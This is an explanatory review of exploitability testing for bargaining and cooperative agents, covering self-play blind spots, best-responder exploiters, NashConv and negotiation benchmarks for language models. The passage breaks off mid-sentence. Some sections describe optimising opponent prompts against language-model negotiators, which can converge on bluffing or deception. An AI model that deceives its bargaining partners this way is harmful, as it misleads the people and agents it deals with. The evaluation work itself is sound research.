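# Exploitability testing of cooperative agents against lowball and adversarial partners

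## Why playing against copies hides pliability

Exploitability testing measures how much an agent loses, or how much its partner gains, when the partner tries to profit from it. The agents are programs that bargain, trade or share resources with others. Some learned a game by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and others are language models that negotiate in ordinary text. Their developers mostly want them to cooperate, and the easiest way to check this is to have an agent play copies of itself. But two copies of an agreeable agent will agree with each other, so a good score doesn't show what either would do if the other side made a very low offer and stuck to it.

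An exploitability test replaces the copy with an *exploiter*, a partner chosen, written or trained to gain at the expense of the agent being tested. The agent's policy (its rule for choosing what to do) normally stays fixed during the test. One common exploiter is the *lowball partner*, which offers the agent a very small share of the gains and concedes little or nothing. An agent is *pliable* if it gives way to pressure or low offers when holding firm would have earned it more.

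*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this with language models. It changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that players earn points for territory they hold without keeping an army for it, which rewards mutual disarmament. In games against their own copies, GPT-4 agents scored higher than agents running on any other model tested, but a single defector could still exploit them. The paper points out that a high score against copies means that an agent can cooperate with itself.

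### The vocabulary of a bargain

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trade that can introduce most of the terms. A buyer values a good at 80, and a seller can supply it at a cost of 40.

This is a *general-sum game*, meaning that the players' total payoff is not fixed. If they trade, they gain 40 units in total. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, one player wins the coin that the other loses, so they cannot both gain. A player's *outside option* is what they get without an agreement, which is zero for both players here. Their *surplus* is what they get from an agreement beyond their outside option. At a price of 50, the seller's surplus is 10 and the buyer's is 30.

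An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Every price between 40 and 80 is Pareto efficient, since changing it helps one side only by hurting the other. Failing to trade is not. The criterion is deliberately weak because the players' payoffs may not be comparable. In the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) compare them to payments in two currencies with an unknown exchange rate. Ten of the first and three of the second beat nine and three, but nobody can rank ten and three against nine and five. *Efficiency* is the share of the available joint surplus that the players realise, however they divide it. In this trade it is 100% at any price and 0% without a deal.

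A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. If the seller accepts any whole price above 40, the buyer's best response is to offer 41. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing policy alone. A buyer who will pay at most 55 and a seller who will accept no less than 55 are in equilibrium, and the same is true if both limits are 45 or 75.

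Bargaining games tend to have many equilibria of this sort. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* describes a game in which two players each demand a whole-dollar share of $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. It counts 101 equilibria, one for every exact split, though there is one more, in which both demand everything and neither can gain by asking for less. Many people would pick 50–50, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, because it is simple and looks fair. But the rules do not favour it over 95–5. Two copies of one agent share whatever habit it has about which split to propose, so they never have to settle a disagreement about it.

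Play between copies of the same agent is called *self-play*, and play between different agents *cross-play*. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes how to compute a score for each from a grid that has the agents along its rows and columns and each pair's score in the corresponding cell. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions they picked up in training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) reported both scores for agents trained by the same method, and raised the cross-play score with a training objective that discourages such conventions. That line of work concerns teams that share a single score, where no partner has a motive to exploit another. In a general-sum game, even a gap of zero doesn't show whether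 the agents can be exploited, as a worked example illustrates.

### Two agents and a hundred units

In the ultimatum game, two players divide 100 units. One proposes a split in whole units. The other accepts or refuses, and if they refuse, both get zero.

Agent P proposes 50 for each side and accepts any positive offer. Agent F also proposes 50, but accepts only offers of 40 or more. The two are indistinguishable in self-play, because one copy offers 50, the other accepts, and the result is an even split with 100% efficiency. P and F get the same result when they play each other.

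When a hostile partner makes a lowball offer of 5 and never changes it, P accepts and gets 5, while the partner keeps 95. F refuses, and both get nothing.

A best-responding partner uses the agent's acceptance rule to choose its offer. If the agent's lowest acceptable offer is *m*, a partner that offers *x* keeps 100 − *x* when *x* is at least *m* and gets zero otherwise, so it does best by offering exactly *m*. It therefore offers 1 to P and keeps 99, but offers 40 to F and keeps 60.

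| Partner | P gets | Efficiency with P | F gets | Efficiency with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| The other agent | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| Lowball partner, always offers 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Best responder | 1 | 100% | 40 | 100% |

Self-play misses all this because the only offer either copy ever receives is 50. The fifty possible agents that propose 50 and have a minimum from 1 to 50 all get the same self-play score, from the one that accepts a single unit to the one that rejects 49. Self-play would only expose a minimum above 50, because the copies would then reject each other's proposals. Cross-play between P and F has the same problem because both agents offer 50.

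In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, including replies to moves that are never made. *Game Theory* points out that Nash equilibrium does not constrain those unused replies. An exploiter tries to make the moves that trigger them. The even split between two copies of P is not an equilibrium, because the proposing copy could gain by offering 1 and keeping 99. P's good self-play score therefore depends on P not making low offers as the proposer, and a stranger might make them.

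Current language models show a similar ambiguity. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone faced a known risk of losing their remaining units. In self-play, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. This could reflect good judgement about the stakes or a fixed habit. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could help nobody, which points to habit.

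The case grew stronger when the experimenters put each model beside five scripted players and computed the most profitable line of play by checking every possible sequence of moves. The models played it in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it happened to be the equal share they would have paid anyway. Most models did respond somewhat to their partners, for example by paying less once the outcome was settled, but not as a best responder would.

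### Efficiency does not measure division

Averaged over the four partners in the table, P's efficiency is 100% and F's is 75%. A benchmark that ranked agents by efficiency would put the pliable agent first because P accepts 5 and F does not. A 95–5 split uses up the whole surplus just as a 50–50 split does, and is just as Pareto efficient. Efficiency falls when F loses a deal by refusing, which is a real loss, but it does not fall when P gives away most of the surplus by accepting.

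Deal rate, a popular score for negotiating agents, has the same blind spot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, ran 13 language models through 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated buyer or seller. Any price between the two sides' limits hands out the full gain from trade, so in negotiations where a deal is possible the deal rate is close to being an efficiency score. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest rate of the 13, closing 99.9% of the possible deals, and came away with 52% of the available surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and came away with 69%. (The paper calls this second figure "surplus efficiency", though it measures the agent's own share and not the pair's joint result.)

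One of the hand-written baselines in that comparison gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer. It kept 39% of the surplus and closed 99.9% of possible deals, matching the best language model's deal rate, so deal rate alone cannot distinguish a negotiator from a rule for conceding.

To fix this, the paper splits the agent's average take into two factors, how often it agrees and how much it gets when it does. Against the lowball partner above, P has a deal rate of 100% and gets 5 units per deal, while F has a deal rate of zero. P gets too little from its deals and F makes none, but a single efficiency figure would have shown only F's problem.

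A group's success rate can mislead in the same way. In the shared-pool game, self-play groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and of Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time. But the Gemini players were left with an expected 20 units each and the Grok players with only 5, because Grok kept paying into a pool that was already safe. When Grok was grouped with another model, the other model always earned more, and most models paid less the more Grok players there were. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok players, though an equal share was 20. Grok's overpayment was visible in its self-play payoffs, if not in its success rate, whereas P's weakness is visible in neither.

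### A stubborn partner and a best responder ask for different things

The lowball partner is a poor stand-in for the best responder, even though both are hostile and leave P with next to nothing. F gets 0 from the lowball partner and 40 from the best responder, so the two tests would rank the agents in opposite orders even if the score counted only the agent's own payoff and ignored efficiency.

Testing an agent against a partner that always offers 5 shows only whether the agent's minimum is 5 or less. It cannot distinguish a minimum of 6 from a minimum of 40. Since this partner will never improve its offer, taking the 5 is the best response to it. Strictly speaking, P has not been pliable in that game, because holding firm would have earned it nothing. F's refusal only makes sense if another partner, or the same partner on another day, would offer more to avoid being refused.

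The best responder is such a partner. It finds the minimum the agent will accept and offers exactly that. Against this partner, P's readiness to accept anything leaves it with 1 unit, when F's acceptance rule would have given it 40. The partner gains 49 units over an even split against P and 10 against F. Formal measures of exploitability start from differences like these.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes an agent trained for cooperative tasks in which some conventions, or ways of working together, earn more than others. The agent tests whether its partner will go along with a more valuable convention before committing to one. With partners that adapt, it earned 10–50% more than the agents it was compared with. With partners locked into one convention, it earned up to 5% less because probing could not change their choice. None of these partners were hostile, so the numbers do not carry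 over to bargaining under pressure. Still, a test that used only rigid partners would have ranked the better agent slightly below the others.

### Kinds of test partner

Testers get their partners in several ways, and the choice largely determines what a result means.

The simplest alternative to a copy is a scripted partner. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated seller lowers its price each round by a fraction of the distance to its secret limit, and the script sets that fraction according to how urgent and aggressive the seller is meant to be. The tester knows exactly how the partner works and every agent faces the same one, so differences in results come from the agents. But a script only tests for failings its author thought of.

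Testers can also draw partners from a population of different agents, which are more like the ordinary strangers an agent will meet. A benchmark may supply such a set, called a *background population*, that the agent did not see in training. Huynh and colleagues give a small example with mixed groups. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but five of them with one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B was not designed as an adversary, but it usually stopped paying in the last round, which caused the failures.

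A tester who wants a result closer to the worst case can use reinforcement learning to train an exploiter against the fixed agent. Anyone can find the best response by hand in the 100-unit game, but training only approximates it in larger games, so a failure to exploit the agent may just mean that the exploiter was weak.

When the opponent is a language model, the search can vary its instructions instead of its network weights. Wang and colleagues generate variants of the opponent's prompt, play each against the fixed target, keep the most profitable and repeat. This process selects only for the opponent's profit, so it may settle on hard bargaining, bluffing or outright deception.

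Finally, some partners behave well at first. Mukobi and colleagues built exploiters that begin by playing exactly like the cooperative GPT-4 agent. Once the other players have disarmed far enough, or three years of game time have passed, the exploiters switch to a policy trained for conquest. Near the end they disarm again to collect their points. An agent that refuses every low offer could still be exploited by such a partner, because the early offers are fair.

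## How exploitability is measured when players can gain together

The usual measure of exploitability comes from two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each of these games has a *value*, which is what a player earns when both sides play equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is the gap between the value and what the strategy earns against an opponent that plays the best response to it.

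*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formula from the partner's side. For a strategy σ₁ used by player 1,

ε₁(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂

where b₂(σ₁) is what player 2 earns with a best response to σ₁, and v₂ is what player 2 earns in equilibrium. Both versions give the same number, because anything extra that player 2 earns comes out of player 1's payoff.

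*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studies a set of old tournament programs, one of which plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The best response is to play rock every time, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%. Rock, paper, scissors has a value of zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 points a round, or 400 over a match of 1,000 rounds. A player that picks evenly at random has an exploitability of zero.

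*NashConv* extends the idea to a whole set of strategies, one for each player. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) defines it for any game as the sum of how much more each player could earn by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. The total is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the scissors-heavy program meets the random player, only the random player could do better, by 0.4, so NashConv is 0.4. *ApproxED* also calls this total "exploitability", whereas *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides it by the number of players, which would give 0.2 here. Published figures are therefore directly comparable only if they follow the same convention.

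### Gain, loss and shortfall

A general-sum game may have no single value to measure from. The game of splitting $100 had more than a hundred equilibria, with very different payoffs. The partner's gain also need not match the agent's loss, because the total can shrink or grow. One number therefore becomes at least three. For an agent A in a game where both players have the same options:

- The *partner's gain* is what a best responder earns against A, minus what a copy of A earns against A.
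- The *agent's loss* is what A earns in self-play, minus what A earns against the best responder.
- The *security shortfall* is A's security level minus the least that any partner can hold A to. The security level is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much these can differ. It is the best-known *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

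Suppose two players play ten rounds and know the number in advance. The security level is 10, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round, and no player can get more than that against a partner who always defects. Three simple agents are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move.

| Agent | Self-play | Against a constant defector | Best responder earns | Agent earns against best responder | Partner's gain | Agent's loss | Security shortfall |
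|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 | 21 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best response to always-cooperate is to defect in all ten rounds, earning 3 in each. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 18 + 3 = 21 and leaves tit-for-tat with 18. A constant defector harms tit-for-tat more, leaving it with 9, because it exploits tit-for-tat in the first round and both players defect in the other nine.

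Always-cooperate loses 20 while its exploiter gains only 10. The other 10 units disappear, because the pair's total falls from 40 to 30.

Always-defect scores zero in all three columns on the right, but earns half as much in self-play as the other two agents. An exploitability of zero therefore doesn't mean an agent is cooperative. A test needs at least two numbers, one for how well the agent does with a willing partner and one for how much a hostile partner can take from it. Tit-for-tat looks good on both, though it isn't perfect on the second.

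NashConv ranks the three strategies the same way as the other exploitability measures. It is 20 for two copies of always-cooperate, 2 for two copies of tit-for-tat and 0 for two copies of always-defect. Any pair of strategies with a NashConv of zero must defect in all ten rounds. If a pair sometimes cooperates, there is a last round in which either player does so. That player could earn 1 more by defecting in that round, and by defecting in every later round would still get at least the 1 per round they were getting before. Since the player can gain by changing strategy alone, the pair is not in equilibrium. Training agents to minimise NashConv in this game would therefore train them not to cooperate.

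A partner who knows which round is last can exploit tit-for-tat by defecting in that round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. Tewolde and colleagues instead decide at random after each round whether to play another. If the chance of another round is at least one half, no partner can do better against tit-for-tat than by cooperating, so the gain from exploiting it is zero. Two copies of tit-for-tat still cooperate with each other.

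Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on one-round versions of four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting has an exploitability of zero, but it earns each player 1 when both could have earned 2 by cooperating.

### The choice of baseline

The partner's gain can also be large when nobody is exploiting anyone. Consider a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Two copies defect in every round and get 10 each. The best response to this agent is to cooperate for nine rounds, earning nothing in the first, and defect in the tenth. That earns the partner 19, a gain of 9 over self-play. But the agent also gets 19, because the partner's cooperation prevents continued mutual defection. A tester who looked only at the partner's gain would wrongly record serious exploitation.

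Another option is to measure exploitability from a "fair" payoff instead of the self-play payoff. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) penalises language models in training for the average amount that a set of adversarial partners earns above such a baseline. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the baseline is the payoff from mutual cooperation, and in negotiation it is an even split.

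This fixes the problem of the feuding agent, but the score can now go below zero. With a constant defector as the only adversary and the ten-round payoffs above, always-cooperate scores +10, because the defector earns 30 against a baseline of 20. Tit-for-tat scores −8 and always-defect −10. Lower is better, so always-defect gets the best score even though it destroys the most surplus. Arumugam and colleagues counter this by also rewarding the agent's own payoff and penalising harm to the joint outcome. They write that no adversary in the set can profitably exploit an agent that scores zero, but a zero average could also come from one adversary that gains 10 and another that loses 10. They point out that the score measures the advantage of their chosen adversaries, not the worst case.

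Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, measured the quantities separately. In their game Coins, two agents move around a small grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They trained a cooperative agent and a selfish one, then built a conditional agent that cooperates until its partner has gained too much by cheating, plays selfishly for a while and returns to cooperation.

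In self-play, the cooperative agent earned 68, the selfish one 2 and the conditional one 63. An agent's safety score is what it earns against a selfish partner minus what a selfish agent earns against that same partner. The cooperative agent scored −58, the conditional one −16 and the selfish one, by definition, zero.

The third measure was how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting. It was −41 with the cooperative agent, −58 with the selfish one and +33 with the conditional one. The same calculation for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma gives −10 for both always-cooperate and always-defect, and +8 for tit-for-tat. A partner has no reason to cooperate with either unconditional agent, and measuring self-play or safety alone would not show this.

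### Deals worse than no deal

In bargaining, accepting less than the outside option is a sign of exploitation that can be identified without choosing a baseline, because the agent would have done better to walk away from that partner. This is true even if refusing would not have brought a better offer later, whereas the case for the agent that turned down 5 units out of 100 depended on that possibility.

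Economists call the rule against accepting a deal that is worse than no deal *individual rationality*. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) apply it to a buyer and seller who each have a private price limit. The buyer must never pay more than their limit, and the seller must never accept less than theirs. They score this separately from the agent's share of the surplus and its deal rate, since a good average could hide violations. They report that frontier language models accept deals that leave them worse off and fail to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. They attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness.

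The price negotiations run by Zhang and colleagues include cases in which the seller's lowest acceptable price is above the buyer's highest. The simulated partner never goes past its own limit, so any agreement in these cases means the agent has broken its own. They report the rate of these agreements separately, with lower being better, whereas a single deal rate would have counted them as successes.

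Results from Wang and colleagues show that an agent can end up far below its outside option. In one of their games, two players divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a joint surplus of 40. Without a deal, both get zero. An opponent optimised against the model GPT-OSS-120B earned an average surplus of 65, more than the whole joint surplus. This required taking 95 of the 100 units on average, which left the model 5 units to cover its cost of 30. The opponent's average surplus was above 40 for five of the six models tested, so all five must have accepted losses they could have avoided by refusing.

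This check misses milder exploitation, though. Agent P, which accepts any positive share of 100 units, never gets less than its outside option of zero. Its security shortfall is also zero, because a player who receives an offer can guarantee itself only the zero it would get by refusing. The exploitation does appear in the partner's gain and P's loss, both 49 against a best responder.

### Powers and Shoham's criteria

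So far the agent has had a fixed policy. An agent that learns during play is harder to judge, because it may do badly at first and because its partner may be learning too. In the mid-2000s, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements for learners in repeated games:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent from a chosen class, the learner's average payoff comes within a small margin ε of what the best response would earn.
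- *Compatibility*: in self-play, it earns within ε of the least it would get in any Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, it earns within ε of its security level.

The learner has to meet all three with high probability after a learning period that does not grow too fast as the margin shrinks.

Earlier proposals required a learner to settle into a *stationary* policy, one that chooses moves with the same probabilities every round, regardless of earlier moves. Powers and Shoham objected that this restricts how an agent plays, when what matters is how much it earns. Tit-for-tat, for example, is not stationary. A learner that assumes its opponents are stationary will always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because that is the best response to any stationary opponent. In their version of the game, it would average 1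 a round against tit-for-tat, whereas cooperating would have earned 3.

The target class is needed because no learner can do its best against every opponent. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, by the same researchers, gives the example of one opponent that always cooperates and another that cooperates until the first defection, then defects forever. A learner can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the second. The paper suggests either restricting the class or comparing the learner with the best it could still achieve after some initial exploration.

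If compatibility in self-play is defined by the equilibria of a single round, an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma meets the requirement, because mutual defection is the round's only equilibrium. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) also changed this requirement. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* instead requires a Pareto-efficient average payoff in self-play, which always-defect does not reach.

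Under this stricter version, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both pass in self-play. Always-cooperate fails on safety, but tit-for-tat never falls more than one unit below its security level however long the game lasts, so its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Tit-for-tat fails targeted optimality if the class includes partners that always cooperate, because it never learns that defecting against them would earn 3 a round. The criteria concern the learner's own reward, so they require it to exploit pliable partners. A developer who wants a cooperative agent may prefer to leave such partners out of the target class.

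### Safe agents that give way

Safety also has a weakness, which Powers and colleagues illustrate with the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or yield. If both dare, both get 0, and if both yield, both get 2. If only one dares, the darer gets 4 and the other gets 1. The security level is 1, because a player who yields always gets at least 1.

A player who knows their opponent is safe in this sense should dare every time, because the opponent has to yield to secure its 1, and the darer collects 4. Two safe learners can therefore never be in equilibrium with each other in this game, since each would do better by always daring. Two copies that took turns daring would average 2.5 each. Compared with that, a constant darer gains 1.5 a round and the safe agent loses 1.5, but the safe agent has no security shortfall because it still gets its 1.

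This happened to the first algorithm that Powers and Shoham built to meet their criteria. In tournaments across many kinds of repeated game, it did better than the other learners against almost every opponent. But it always yielded to a program called BullyMixed, which commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff once its opponent has adapted. The bullying programs, however, finished near the bottom in self-play.

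Powers and colleagues respond to the general worry that an outsider who knows how a learner works could exploit it. They argue that the outsider may use that knowledge to coordinate on an outcome that is good for both, and that in more adversarial games the security level limits the learner's losses. That limit offers little protection in bargaining, where the security level may be zero.

When Agent P is the one receiving offers, it accepts anything positive, and this rule meets all three criteria if the target class is partners who never change their offer. Its self-play is efficient, it never gets less than zero, and accepting is the best response to an offer that will never improve. Agent F, which holds out for 40, fails targeted optimality when the fixed offer is 5. Agent P would therefore pass and Agent F would fail, unless the target class included partners that offer more after a refusal.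 The criteria put no limit on the partner's gain, so a tester interested in exploitation has to measure that as well.

### Why a measured figure is a lower bound

The partner's gain is defined by the most profitable of all possible partners, but testers can only try some of them. If the most profitable partner they find earns 12 more than in self-play, the true gain is at least 12 and may be much higher. The measured security shortfall is also a lower bound, since an untried partner might hold the agent to an even lower payoff.

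Timbers and colleagues tested how much exploitability their trained exploiter could find in simple strategies, using a simplified form of two-player poker where they could calculate the true value. It found 98.9% of the true value for a player that acts at random but only 69% for one that always calls. An older search method that uses hand-written poker knowledge found 64.6% for the random player and 99.1% for the caller. Either method alone would have missed about a third of one player's exploitability, so it is sensible to run several exploiters and keep the highest figure. Even the highest figure may be too low. In rock, paper, scissors, the most successful exploiter from a population of 43 programs won on average about three quarters as much as trained exploiters did.

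In large games, researchers usually don't know an agent's true exploitability, so they can't check their estimates against it. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which studied a version of Diplomacy without messages, used two exploiters for each agent and reported the results as lower bounds. Mukobi and colleagues also built particular exploiters to estimate what one or two defectors could gain, because finding the best possible exploiters was too difficult.

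Random variation can make measured exploitability higher than the true value. The random player in rock, paper, scissors cannot be exploited, but Lanctot and colleagues measured its exploitability at 9.31 points per 1,000-round match. They attributed this partly to taking the highest of many noisy averages. Testing the highest-scoring exploiter again in new games would remove that source of error.

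The lower-bound argument also does not apply to the agent's loss, because a best responder maximises its own payoff, which isn't always what hurts the agent most. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat loses 2 units to its best responder but 11 to a constant defector, which earns only 12. An exploiter may do less harm as it becomes more profitable, so a reported loss means little unless the report names the partner that caused it.

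A low exploitability score does not prove that an agent is skilled. The paper on Diplomacy without messages describes a group of agents that all play pre-arranged moves and unite to defeat anyone who deviates from those moves. A newcomer could gain little against this group, even if its members played badly.

Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one losing line with a program that always resigns. A best responder beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable. The researchers suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. It would need a great deal against the first program and none against the second.

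## Scripted hard bargainers and greedy role-players

The simplest hostile partner picks the outcome it likes best and waits for the other side to give way. Littman and Stone (2001) named this strategy Bully in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. They were interested in radio spectrum auctions, where bidders cannot legally negotiate with each other but can still make threats through their bids.

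For each move it could make, Bully works out which reply would earn the other player the most. It then chooses the move whose reply leaves Bully best off, and repeats that move every round. If M₁(i, j) and M₂(i, j) are the payoffs to Bully and to the other player when Bully plays i and the other plays j, then Bully plays

i* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmaxⱼ M₂(i, j)

and "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. When two players each demand a whole-dollar share of $100, the best reply to a demand for 99 is to ask for 1, so Bully demands 99. It stops short of 100 because every reply would then earn the other player nothing, and when replies tie, Bully assumes the one that is worst for itself. The program BullyMixed, to which Powers and Shoham's first algorithm always yielded, works on the same principle.

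Littman and Stone paired Bully with two simple learners using Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of what each move earns. One learner had a memory of its own last move, and the other had no memory. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and only the last 5,000 counted toward the results.

In this version of Chicken, both players get 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. Bully dared every time and averaged about 3.37 a round against either learner. The learners mostly yielded, which left them with about 1.5, their security level. Another partner, Godfather, aims for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels. If the other player doesn't do its part, Godfather holds it to its security level in the next round. Godfather and the learner with a memory settled on yielding together,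 for about 3 each, twice what that learner got against Bully.

A bully gains only if giving way is the other player's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and the learners defect too, so Bully averaged only 1.2 a round. Godfather earned 2.95 in the same game with the learner that had a memory. Two Bullies playing Chicken would both dare forever and get 1 each, less than either could get by yielding.

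Stubbornness can help both sides. In one game, players do best when they choose the same move, and they earn 3 if they match on one move but only 1 if they match on the other. Bully sticks to the better move and the learners follow. Bully earned 2.85, while pairs of learners averaged between 1.4 and 1.9. A stubborn partner therefore tests for exploitation only if it has committed to a strategy that lowers the agent's payoff.

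### A simulated partner with hidden traits

Bully repeats one move forever, but most hard bargainers concede a little when it suits them. TERMS-Bench (May 2026), the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used to compare deal rates, has a scripted partner of this kind. For each price negotiation, the script draws three hidden traits: the partner's *reservation price*, which is the limit beyond which it prefers no deal; its urgency, a number from 0 to 1; and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only the partner's offers and messages.

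The partner never accepts a price beyond its limit. If an offer is within the limit, the partner accepts it with probability

σ(α·v + β·u − γ·t + ρ·s + ξ·r)

where σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The better the offer is for the partner, the larger *v* is. The partner's urgency is *u*, and *t* shrinks as the deadline approaches. The last two terms depend on how the agent has been bargaining: *s* is the average size of its recent concessions, as a fraction of the public price range, and *r* is 1 if its latest concession was under a tenth of that range and 0 otherwise. The weights ρ and ξ depend on the partner's stance.

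An aggressive partner in the benchmark's harshest setting has ρ = −2.25 and ξ = −1.20. If it would otherwise accept an offer half the time, the chance drops to 23% when the agent has hardly moved since its previous offer, and to 44% when the agent has been conceding a tenth of the price range per round. With a conciliatory partner in the milder settings, holding still raises the same 50% chance to 60%. An agent therefore needs to work out what kind of partner it has before it can tell whether holding firm will help.

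If the partner rejects an offer and keeps talking, it moves its price a fraction of the way towards its limit, with a little random noise. The fraction grows with urgency and shrinks when the agent has been making large concessions, so an agent that concedes quickly to win goodwill gets smaller concessions in return. Suppose a seller with a limit of 40 last asked for 80 and would normally cover 30% of the distance, asking for 68 next. If the agent has been conceding a tenth of the price range per round, an aggressive seller in the mildest setting cuts the 30% to 20% and asks for 72. In the harshest setting, it cuts the 30% to 4% and asks for 78.4.

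The partner can walk away only in the second half of the negotiation, and only in response to an offer beyond its limit. If an offer is beyond the limit by a tenth of the price range, the partner has an 18% chance of walking away at the halfway point and a 50% chance in the last round. An agent that holds firm at a price the partner could accept never risks a walkout, though it may run out of rounds.

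After the script selects an action, it draws a tone and a posture for the accompanying message, and GPT-5.2 writes the text. The wording does not affect the price. Zhang and colleagues combine these parts into six families of partner and don't tell the agent which one it is facing.

| Family | How strongly the agent's recent moves affect it | What its messages convey |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mildly | Its real stance |
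| Taciturn | Mildly | Nothing useful |
| Expressive | Strongly | Its real stance |
| Strategic | Strongly | Nothing useful |
| Stochastic | Moderately, with very noisy prices | Weak and noisy hints |
| Adversarial | Most strongly | Hostility and pressure |

In the adversarial family, 80% of partners are aggressive. In the other five, the three stances are equally likely.

Each family appears in three regimes. In the first, a range of prices would suit both sides. The second has the same kind of price range, but the partner is in more of a hurry. In the third, the lowest price the seller will accept is above the highest the buyer will pay, so no deal can benefit both. Every agent plays 100 negotiations for each pairing of family and regime, or 1,800 in total. The agent is the buyer in half of them and makes the opening offer in half.

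### How 13 language models did against it

Among models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the share of the surplus captured ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures describe the models of spring 2026.

GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues included as an older and weaker reference, closed 52% of possible deals and captured only 19% of the surplus. All three hand-written baselines did better. The stubborn baseline, which conceded only 1% of the remaining distance with each offer, captured 27% of the surplus, while the one that conceded 30% captured 39%.

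Most agents earned less surplus against the adversarial family than against any other. This doesn't show that they were pliable, because even a perfect bargainer would probably earn less from a partner that concedes less, turns down more offers and sends more hostile messages. To show pliability, a test has to change the pressure while keeping the available bargain the same.

Candid and Taciturn partners follow the same pricing rules and differ only in how much their messages reveal, as do Expressive and Strategic partners. A good negotiator should do at least as well when the partner's language reveals its stance, because it can always ignore the language. Yet all 13 models captured less surplus from the partners that revealed their stance. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine of the models it was too large to attribute to chance.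 Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages lead the models to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle.

The size of this effect depends on the setting. In a second version, the researchers took prices from an Amazon catalogue of 831 products and told the agents what was for sale. The penalty shrank for all 11 models they retested, typically by 0.040, a large drop given that the largest original penalty was 0.063. The researchers explain that knowing a product's price makes an agent somewhat less sensitive to the partner's tone. The ranking of the models barely changed.

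### Separating bad guesses from bad decisions

Zhang and colleagues knew the partner's exact rules, so they could compute a reference policy, or oracle, that plays about as well as possible against that partner. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, earning 77% and 76% of the oracle's surplus.

To find out why models fall short, the researchers reran negotiations with extra information. In one version they gave the model the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden traits, updated every round. In another they told it the true traits. If U is the average payoff in each condition, the gap to the oracle splits into

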